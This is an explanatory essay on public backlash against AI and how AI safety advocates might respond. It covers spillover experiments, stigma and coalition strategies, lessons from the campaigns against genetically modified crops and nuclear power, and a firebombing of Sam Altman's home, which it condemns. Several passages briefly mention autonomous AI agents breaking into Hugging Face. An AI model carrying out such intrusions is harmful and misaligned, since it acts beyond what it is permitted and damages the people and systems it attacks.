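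The one contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would pass the usual threshold for significance by luck even if none were true. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the threshold. It did not reappear in the third and largest experiment, which they ran partly to check the earlier results.

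The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make individuals care less about bias or misinformation soon afterwards. The post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes too far in treating them as proof that the distraction claim is false. Individuals can easily worry about two things, but a legislature has limited time and a newspaper limited space, and critics are often complaining about how that time and space are used. Hoes and Gilardi also collected answers on petitions and support for AI policies, but their article reports results only on capability, likelihood and impact.

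The experiments also don't show whether a law can satisfy the demand for action, as Masley fears data center bans will. He is worried about people who have already got something they asked for, but Hoes and Gilardi's participants had only read the news.

### When one system's failure counts against others

*Algorithmic Transference* (2023), by the marketing researchers Chiara Longoni, Luca Cian and Ellie Kyung, reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants on how people react when a government's AI system makes a mistake. Learning that one algorithm had failed lowered people's expectations of another algorithm more than learning that one official had failed lowered their expectations of another official. The researchers attribute this to a belief that AI systems are all much alike, whereas people vary.

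Aikaterina Manoli and colleagues found a similar pattern in moral judgments in *The AI Double Standard* (2024). In their first experiment, 720 people read about a chatbot or human assistant that behaved immorally, and they then thought worse of assistants of that kind in general. The second experiment, with 684 people, gave the assistant a name and asked about all AIs or all humans. Participants still thought worse of AIs in general after one behaved badly, but this did not happen with humans.

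That comparison favors humans for a reason unrelated to stigma. Participants have met thousands of people and know not to judge the rest by one rude human assistant. Most have used only a few AI systems, and these may well share designs and training data, so it is reasonable to generalize somewhat from one to others.

Later work suggests that spillover can affect which tools people use. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment in which people worked with several algorithms on different prediction tasks. When one algorithm performed badly, people became less willing to use unrelated ones. The paper notes that spillover studies have usually relied on separate systems or hypothetical scenarios.

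None of these experiments asked whether people wanted new laws. A person can trust a tool less and simply stop using it.

### A warning about energy

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the political question. The researchers randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read one of two messages or none. One message said that AI consumes as much energy as whole countries, and the other said that AI can save energy in buildings. Attributing the message to a scientist rather than a journalist made almost no difference.

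The table compares each message with no message. The scales for the environment, regulation and thermostat questions run from −100 to 100.

| Outcome | Warning about energy use | Message about energy savings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | −29.4 | +20.5 |
| Belief that AI will be good for humanity | −10.5 | No clear effect |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | +5.4 | No clear effect |
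| Support for subsidizing AI heating and cooling systems | −6.3 | +15.4 |
| Intention to use AI in future | −9.3 | No clear effect |
| Preference for an AI thermostat over an ordinary one | No clear effect | +11.2 |

The warning changed beliefs far more than it changed support for rules. Support was already fairly high without any message, at about 42, so a gain of 5.4 points is small. The evidence for a drop in support for subsidies is weak, because the drop disappears without controls for age, previous AI use and similar differences.

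The warning also worsened attitudes on matters other than the environment. People who read it became more pessimistic about what AI would do to humanity and planned to use it less, but they were no less willing to choose an AI thermostat, refrigerator or washing machine. Positive attitudes spread too. The message about efficient buildings raised people's stated willingness to pay for a chatbot subscription by 8 points, although chatbots have little in common with buildings.

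The lower intention to use AI is weak evidence of stigma, because someone who has just read that AI uses enormous amounts of electricity has a direct reason to use it less. Brodeur and colleagues also note that the two messages differed in scope, with the warning covering AI in general and the favorable message covering building technology. This may explain why the warning affected broad attitudes while the favorable message mostly affected views of products.

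A field experiment by Yotam Margalit and a colleague is similarly limited as evidence here. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* reports that learning about risks such as racial bias lowered support for governments' use of AI. Racial bias is a risk of that use, so people were responding to the risk they had read about.

### The missing experiment

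Few published tests measure whether a warning about frontier AI also raises support for restricting harmless uses. Campaigners already use alarm about frontier AI to argue for limits on harmless uses. After AI executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, the campaign strategist Chris Rose argued in *A Strategic Opportunity On AI* (2026) that governments should halt data center construction to give themselves and the public time and control. Data centers also run everyday services, so it matters whether voters who hear about rogue agents would support limits on those services too.

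An experiment could randomly assign participants to five groups, each of which reads one of these:

1. A text unrelated to technology.
2. A warning about frontier AI, for example an account of the Hugging Face break-in.
3. The same warning, plus a paragraph explaining that tools such as meeting transcription do not pose this danger.
4. A warning about an everyday use, such as companion chatbots that mishandle suicidal teenagers.
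5. An equally frightening warning about another technology, such as engineered viruses.

The fifth group reads the virus warning because fear can make people want more regulation of everything. If that warning raised support for AI rules as much as the AI warning did, the effect would come from fear in general and not from a judgment about AI. Each group should read many versions of its text, as in the protest trial, where Ostarek and colleagues wrote more than 30 for each argument. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation would require about 1,600 people per group, or 8,000 in total, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

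The main outcome would be support for specific measures. A 2026 survey, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), asks people on a seven-point scale whether AI "requires regulation." That is useful for comparing results with other polls, but a person who wants outside tests of frontier models and a person who wants chatbots out of public libraries could give the same answer. Participants should therefore rate two separate lists:

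- **Rules for frontier AI:** outside testing before release, and government power to stop a dangerous training run.
- **Limits on low-risk uses:** bans on AI transcription of council meetings, on AI translation of hospital leaflets that a person then checks, and on tutoring programs that give hints instead of answers.

Participants would also rate the risk and benefit of each everyday use. If the frontier warning made them want to ban transcription without making them think it was riskier, that would be evidence of stigma in the strict sense. The researchers could also observe behavior by letting participants choose whether to finish a dull task with an AI tool or more slowly by hand, and by offering them real petitions about both kinds of rule to sign.

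The main views about public opinion predict different results:

| View | Frontier warning: support for frontier rules | Frontier warning: support for limits on low-risk uses | Everyday warning: support for frontier rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad feeling spreads across all AI | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| People tell uses apart | Rises | No change | No change |
| Worries compete | Rises | Falls | Falls |
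| Fear raises demand for any rule | Rises, but no more than after the virus warning | Rises, but no more than after the virus warning | Rises, but no more than after the virus warning |

The first view fits the affect heuristic and the work on moral spillover. GovAI's review *What does the public think about AI?* provides evidence for the second, since it found that support for AI varies widely with the task. Trippenbach and colleagues want anger about chatbots and jobs to build support for rules that also cover catastrophic risks, which is the result in the last column of the first row. They warn that the anger could lead only to symbolic measures.

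Judging from the energy experiment, the frontier warning would probably make people more pessimistic about AI in general and somewhat more supportive of frontier rules, with a smaller effect on their support for banning particular tools they find useful. The third group would show how much of that smaller effect a single clarifying paragraph could remove.

The same participants could help test Masley's fear. Before answering, a random half of each group would read that their state had just paused data center construction. If that half supported frontier rules less than the other half did, the pause would have satisfied some of the demand for action.

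A single session cannot show whether stigma lasts, so the researchers should question all participants again a few months later. They should also show some participants a reply from an AI company, because nobody knows whether it would reassure people any better than the favorable account of irradiated pork did.

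## The dispute over how AI safety advocates should treat the backlash

AI safety advocates, who work to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, have to decide how to respond to public anger, though no one has yet measured whether alarm about frontier AI spreads to harmless uses of AI. They have proposed encouraging the anger, organizing it, leaving it alone or publicly distancing themselves from it. Each proposal assumes something about how voters and politicians behave, and the fights over crops, reactors, nuclear waste and data centers offer some evidence on whether those assumptions are true.

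### Stigma as a brake

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, argued in 2023 that moral condemnation could slow AI more than any law.

1. People treat things that hurt them as evil and shun whoever is involved. Everyday AI products will do the hurting, through lost jobs, sexual uses such as deepfake pornography, and violence.
2. AI companies need researchers, investors and suppliers, who all care about their reputations. Researchers are especially vulnerable because they are used to prestige and could easily find other well-paid work.
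3. Shunning needs no legislature and can cross borders. It also makes bans easier to agree on, as with chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s.
4. Stigma could therefore delay human-level AI more than regulation alone.

Miller first forecast the backlash without taking a side. Later that year, he called global stigma the only feasible way to slow the AI race. He ruled out violence, which he expected to backfire.

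One of Miller's readers objected that anger about everyday products would lead to limits on those products, while most of the danger lies elsewhere. Miller replied that a few million committed people would be enough, since they would far outnumber the people in the industry. He also expected stigma to spread by association, from an AI laboratory to its parent company and then to its banks and landlords. That spread would make stigma more effective at slowing AI development but harder to direct at the dangerous work, because it would also affect harmless uses and the people who test models for danger.

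The best evidence for Miller's argument is the European campaign against genetically modified crops, which changed what shops sold and government policy in about three years. But insulin made by genetically modified microbes largely escaped the stigma, because patients could see its benefit. AI resembles insulin in this respect, since more than a billion people use it.

The nuclear cases are less encouraging. Costs and weak demand, more than stigma, stopped American utilities from ordering reactors. The taboo on nuclear weapons discouraged governments from using them but not from building them, and Miller needs a stigma that stops people from building the technology. Dread of nuclear waste helped block the Yucca Mountain repository, which was meant to contain that waste.

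His predictions about money and talent have not come true so far. Anthropic is preparing to go public, and the more than 1,300 people who signed July's statement on pacing AI development were employees of AI companies.

### A coalition around jobs, children and data centers

Alex McCoy and John Sherman want to organize public anger at AI. McCoy leads work with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, and Sherman, a former television producer, is president of the AI Risk Network. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* sets out their case.

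1. The AI industry has far more money than safety advocates, so advocates need organized voters.
2. Few voters put extinction first. Many worry about jobs, children, surveillance or a data center near their home.
3. These worries have a common source in companies that answer to nobody outside them. McCoy calls the worries "symptoms."
4. Advocates should therefore campaign on them and bring rules for frontier AI into the same coalition.

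Sherman's main concern is extinction, but he says "we have to take side roads to get to the destination." PauseAI, a campaign group with chapters in more than 15 countries, agrees only in part. A 2026 PauseAI campaign used job losses to start conversations about catastrophe, but the group avoids general hostility to AI and makes a single demand, a pause under a binding international treaty. It can revoke a chapter's right to use its name. PauseAI says a member of the European Parliament told its February conference that she agreed with the group but needed more public support.

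The main worry about a coalition is that the partners will leave once they get what they want. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would "be overwhelmed by passionate people" with a poor understanding of the problem. McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and the groups that take part will shape the result. Extinction ranks last among the public's worries about AI, so advocates who campaign on it alone have little to lose by campaigning alongside other groups.

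The data center votes in November 2026 support both sides. They show how much public opposition a coalition could draw on, but none of the measures regulated an AI model. The campaign against genetically modified crops had a similar weakness. It united environmentalists, consumer groups, religious groups and farmers, who opposed genetic modification for different reasons. The resulting law regulated the technique regardless of how hazardous a particular plant was.

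California's 1976 law on nuclear waste responded to public worry by barring new reactors until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of the waste. The government never approved one, so the law became an indefinite ban. A state could attach a similar condition to tax exemptions for large data centers by requiring outside tests of the models that companies train there. Such a requirement would improve safety only if a careful company could pass the tests.

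Coalitions have also worked on a specific bill. Labor unions and AI safety groups both supported SB 53 in California.

### The case against a mass movement

In September 2025, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that advocates should not build a popular movement.

1. Useful rules for frontier AI have to change as the technology does. A movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, would now be asking for something unworkable.
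2. Movements change their demands badly, because members see a change as betrayal. AI safety also lacks a visible measure of success, like the number of road deaths, that could justify a new demand.
3. More popular causes, such as the environment or opposition to big corporations, will therefore take the movement over.
4. Politicians value public support as a sign of the wider mood. If wealthy donors pay to organize it, opponents can dismiss even genuine support as manufactured.
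5. Advocates should therefore protect their credibility as experts and leave public campaigns to narrow groups with their own members, such as Encode, which speaks for young people.

Leicht also fears that the public will blame respectable organizations for the conduct of protesters. But social movement researchers have found that a radical group can help moderates. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab gives the example of Insulate Britain, whose roadblocks were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation and helped more moderate groups. Leicht replies that this works only when people can tell the groups apart, and that they probably can't if the same donors fund both.

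He cites the Senate's 2025 vote against limiting state AI laws as proof of what unforced public support can do. But organized groups had campaigned for that result, so the vote better supports his advice about narrow groups. The passage of SB 53, which Encode helped sponsor, also supports that advice.

McCoy describes Leicht's view as a kind of "anti-politics." The strongest evidence for McCoy is that a backlash formed without the safety advocates. Hundreds of local groups now oppose data centers, and the advocates' absence from popular politics did not keep other causes from dominating the issue. Leicht answers that support for regulation already exists and that advocates are more likely to run short of credibility than of support. Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 despite favorable polls counts against Leicht's view, because unorganized support is easy to ignore.

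The older cases divide in a similar way. The NIH took a few years to relax the guidelines that scientists had written for genetic engineering, while Europe's rules on genetically engineered crops, which followed a popular campaign, took more than two decades to change. However, specialists and Congress chose Yucca Mountain as a nuclear waste site without Nevada's consent, and the state stopped the project. Experts can write a better rule, but it also needs the acceptance of people with the power to block it.

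The inside approach has its own fragility. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required some openness from developers, and President Trump rescinded it.

### Keeping the targets apart

Masley wants advocates to distinguish themselves from the backlash publicly, even when it might seem to help them.

1. Many popular claims about AI and the environment are false, such as the claim that each request to a chatbot uses a bottle of water.
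2. People who think AI is a wasteful toy find it hard to believe that it could be dangerously capable.
3. Warnings about advanced AI already sound extreme, so advocates need a reputation for accuracy on simple questions that anyone can check.
4. Advocates should therefore correct false claims, including those made by potential allies.

Masley does not want to shun opponents of data centers. He would treat them as intelligent friends who are wrong about one question.

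The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a way to distinguish between kinds of AI. In a 2025 essay, *Keep the Future Human*, he argued that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. A program that predicts protein shapes is highly capable but narrow, and a self-driving car is autonomous but does only one job. Aguirre wants governments to limit the computing power used for systems that combine all three qualities and hold their developers strictly liable for harm, while encouraging companies to build useful tools.

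Masley's approach may lose allies without winning much trust. A resident worried about a real rise in electricity bills may hear a correction about water as a defense of the company. One sympathetic reader told Masley it was hard to show that honesty helps in public debate, because critics invent stories about his circle anyway.

Past campaigns give little reason to expect accuracy to win a political fight. Pusztai's flawed potato study helped a campaign that went on to win, an unscientific attack on irradiated pork had more influence than a favorable account, and the NRC staff's findings did not revive the Yucca Mountain project.

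Accuracy matters more for what a victory achieves. Americans who expected a reactor accident to produce a mushroom cloud could not easily judge which reactor rules mattered. Voters can accept rules that treat some projects differently from others, as they did in Defiance, Ohio, which banned only the larger data centers. But a data center's size does not show whether it trains models or runs them, and nobody in Ohio had a reason to ask for that distinction.

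Aguirre's line is harder to draw now than when he proposed it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were autonomous, general and highly capable at hacking, and companies sell similar agents for ordinary office work. He could answer that a company can keep the benefits by removing one of those qualities, for example by requiring a person to approve each important step. That would make some products slower, but it would hurt users much less than losing the model.

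### The crop protests as a guide

In 2023 Charlie Harrison, a researcher who had joined several AI protests, studied the European campaigns against genetically modified crops to see what AI campaigners could learn from them. He agreed with a reader that Europe had over-regulated the crops, but he wanted to understand how a small number of protesters had changed policy so quickly.

Harrison thought AI protesters should stress injustice by pointing to executives who admit that AI could kill everyone and build it anyway. Slogans about a 10% chance of extinction don't give people anyone to blame. Campaigners against genetically modified crops blamed Monsanto, while AI protesters often blamed an arms race or "Moloch," their name for a contest that nobody controls.

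He recommended finding allies and favored artists, whose copyright lawsuits could make it harder to train models on their work. He doubted that groups focused on bias and surveillance would cooperate, because some of them dismissed talk of extinction.

**Prepare for trigger events.** Campaigners cannot choose when an event like the mad cow scandal happens, so they need an organization in place beforehand.

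Some of Harrison's judgments have lasted better than others.

| Harrison's judgment in 2023 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| AI companies probably lobby less than the biotech industry did | Out of date. One pro-AI political network claims to have raised $140 million, about what biotech companies spent on US lobbying from 1998 to 2003 |
| ChatGPT hardly changed public opinion | Wrong for the United States. Pew found that the share more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 |
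| The lack of political allies is the main obstacle to a pause | Less true. Several members of Congress have proposed pauses or bans, but none has passed |
| Small protests can attract wide coverage | Held. A London march of a few hundred people in February 2026 reached the BBC |
| Groups focused on present harms are unlikely allies | Too pessimistic. Such groups helped to organize the London march |
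| US states are unlikely to compete to set the strictest AI rules | Held for models, since New York weakened its law to match California's. Data center bans, however, spread quickly from town to town |
| A trigger event could change public opinion quickly | Unsettled. The Hugging Face break-in moved legislators, but polls show no clear jump |

Harrison expected companies to resist consumer pressure because they were not building models for short-term profit. That reason is weaker now that Anthropic is preparing to go public. He did not foresee that data centers would become the main target of the backlash. His advice to find a villain has also looked riskier since April 2026.

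### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set an outside gate on fire and hurt nobody. Police arrested a 20-year-old Texan at OpenAI's headquarters, where prosecutors say he threatened to burn down the building and kill everyone inside. They also say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). His lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. He pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson (Newsday, 2026), and he also faces federal charges.

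Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) reports that the suspect had written about extinction from AI and had belonged to PauseAI's online forum for about two years. PauseAI said he had no role in the group and had posted about 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but the group had flagged one as ambiguous.

Critics blamed the attack on apocalyptic warnings about AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a longtime critic of AI safety campaigns, said in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that apocalyptic talk can radicalize anxious young people "even without explicit calls for violence." Tech Policy Press' *Less apocalyptic rhetoric can help mitigate anti-tech violence* compares the attack to the bombings by Ted Kaczynski, who justified them by citing the disaster he expected technology to cause. Dossier's *AI doomers built a radical ideology*,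 a partisan essay, argues that if only consequences matter and extinction is a serious possibility, almost any act to prevent it could seem justified once ordinary politics has failed.

The philosophical argument for violence fails even if only consequences matter. An attack on one executive would not stop that person's company, let alone its competitors, and it would discredit everyone else who wants AI regulated. A research review that Harrison cites found that violent protest was less successful than peaceful protest at changing policy and opinion. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, Zvi Mowshowitz explains that people stress these practical objections because nearly everyone already agrees that such violence is immoral.

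The worry that warnings about AI could radicalize people is more serious. *You can't trust violence* calls it a double standard to blame people who raise awareness of a danger for someone else's crime. It is right about blame, since a true warning does not become false because someone reacts to it violently. But advocates can still ask whether their wording raises the risk of violence. Mowshowitz, who shares their fears about AI, thinks a few advocates need to address their own rhetoric.

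McCoy's allies give a different explanation. Transformer suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm without first building a movement that could turn fear into political action. Climate campaigners have warned of disaster for decades, it argues, without the violence against oil executives that would follow if such warnings reliably radicalized people. Many people outside AI safety circles also cheered the attack online, much as some had celebrated the killing of a health insurance executive in 2024. Their anger seemed to be about unaccountable billionaires and had little to do with extinction.

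The evidence for both explanations is thin. Millions of people have heard that AI could end humanity and almost none have attacked anyone, so the warning alone is not enough to cause violence, though it may give a disturbed person a target. Finding an organized, nonviolent group did not stop the suspect. The climate comparison is inexact because some AI advocates predict that everyone could die within years, a more urgent claim than most climate warnings. Police arrested two more people that weekend on suspicion of shooting at Altman's house. They reportedly had no connection to the first suspect, and their motives are unclear.

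The two explanations lead to compatible precautions. Advocates can state the danger as they see it, give frightened people something lawful to do, and watch for members who are drifting toward violence. A speaker quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said that preventing radicalization "needs to be an active, ongoing effort," but did not blame the safety community.

Sherman's case shows how easily advocates can mishandle the backlash. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, dropped him about two weeks after hiring him, after clips surfaced of him saying that the right reaction to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the race down.

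The attack also weakens the case for the personal stigma Miller described. He forecast that landlords would refuse to rent to AI researchers and that police might find them too disgusting to protect. Masley has urged caution about how advocates describe particular people. A campaign can follow Harrison's advice about injustice by condemning a company's decision, such as releasing a model without outside tests, without bringing up its executives' private lives or homes.

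### Advice that all four camps could accept

All four camps could accept a specific act as the target, such as training a much more capable model without letting outsiders test it. "AI" is too broad because it includes uses like a machine-translated hospital leaflet that a translator has checked. Miller could still try to make the act shameful, as the nuclear taboo does with the first use of nuclear weapons. A coalition could explain the target to voters who care more about jobs, and Leicht and Masley would like it because it is narrow and accurate. Saying which uses a proposal leaves alone takes a sentence or two and gives worried users less reason to oppose it.

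AI safety advocates could also agree to draft a measure before the next incident. After Fukushima, Germany closed reactors within days because politicians already understood closure as an option. After the Hugging Face break-in, Sanders and Casar took until September to announce a bill, and its definition of superintelligence may cover chatbots already on sale. PauseAI has built a rapid-response system, but when it used the system in 2026 for the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, it sent out information rather than a bill. A draft could start from the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models that New York dropped from the RAISE Act.

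The draft should name the agency that would enforce it. It should also require a review every year or two, which would partly answer Leicht's worry about outdated demands. It should go to a legislature, since a planning board cannot order a test of a model.

Leicht would still object to a mass campaign for the draft, and the camps would still disagree about whether to help a town that wants to ban a data center. Sherman would join the town's campaign at once. Masley would first check the town's water figures, and if electricity bills turned out to be the real problem, he could tell the town so.
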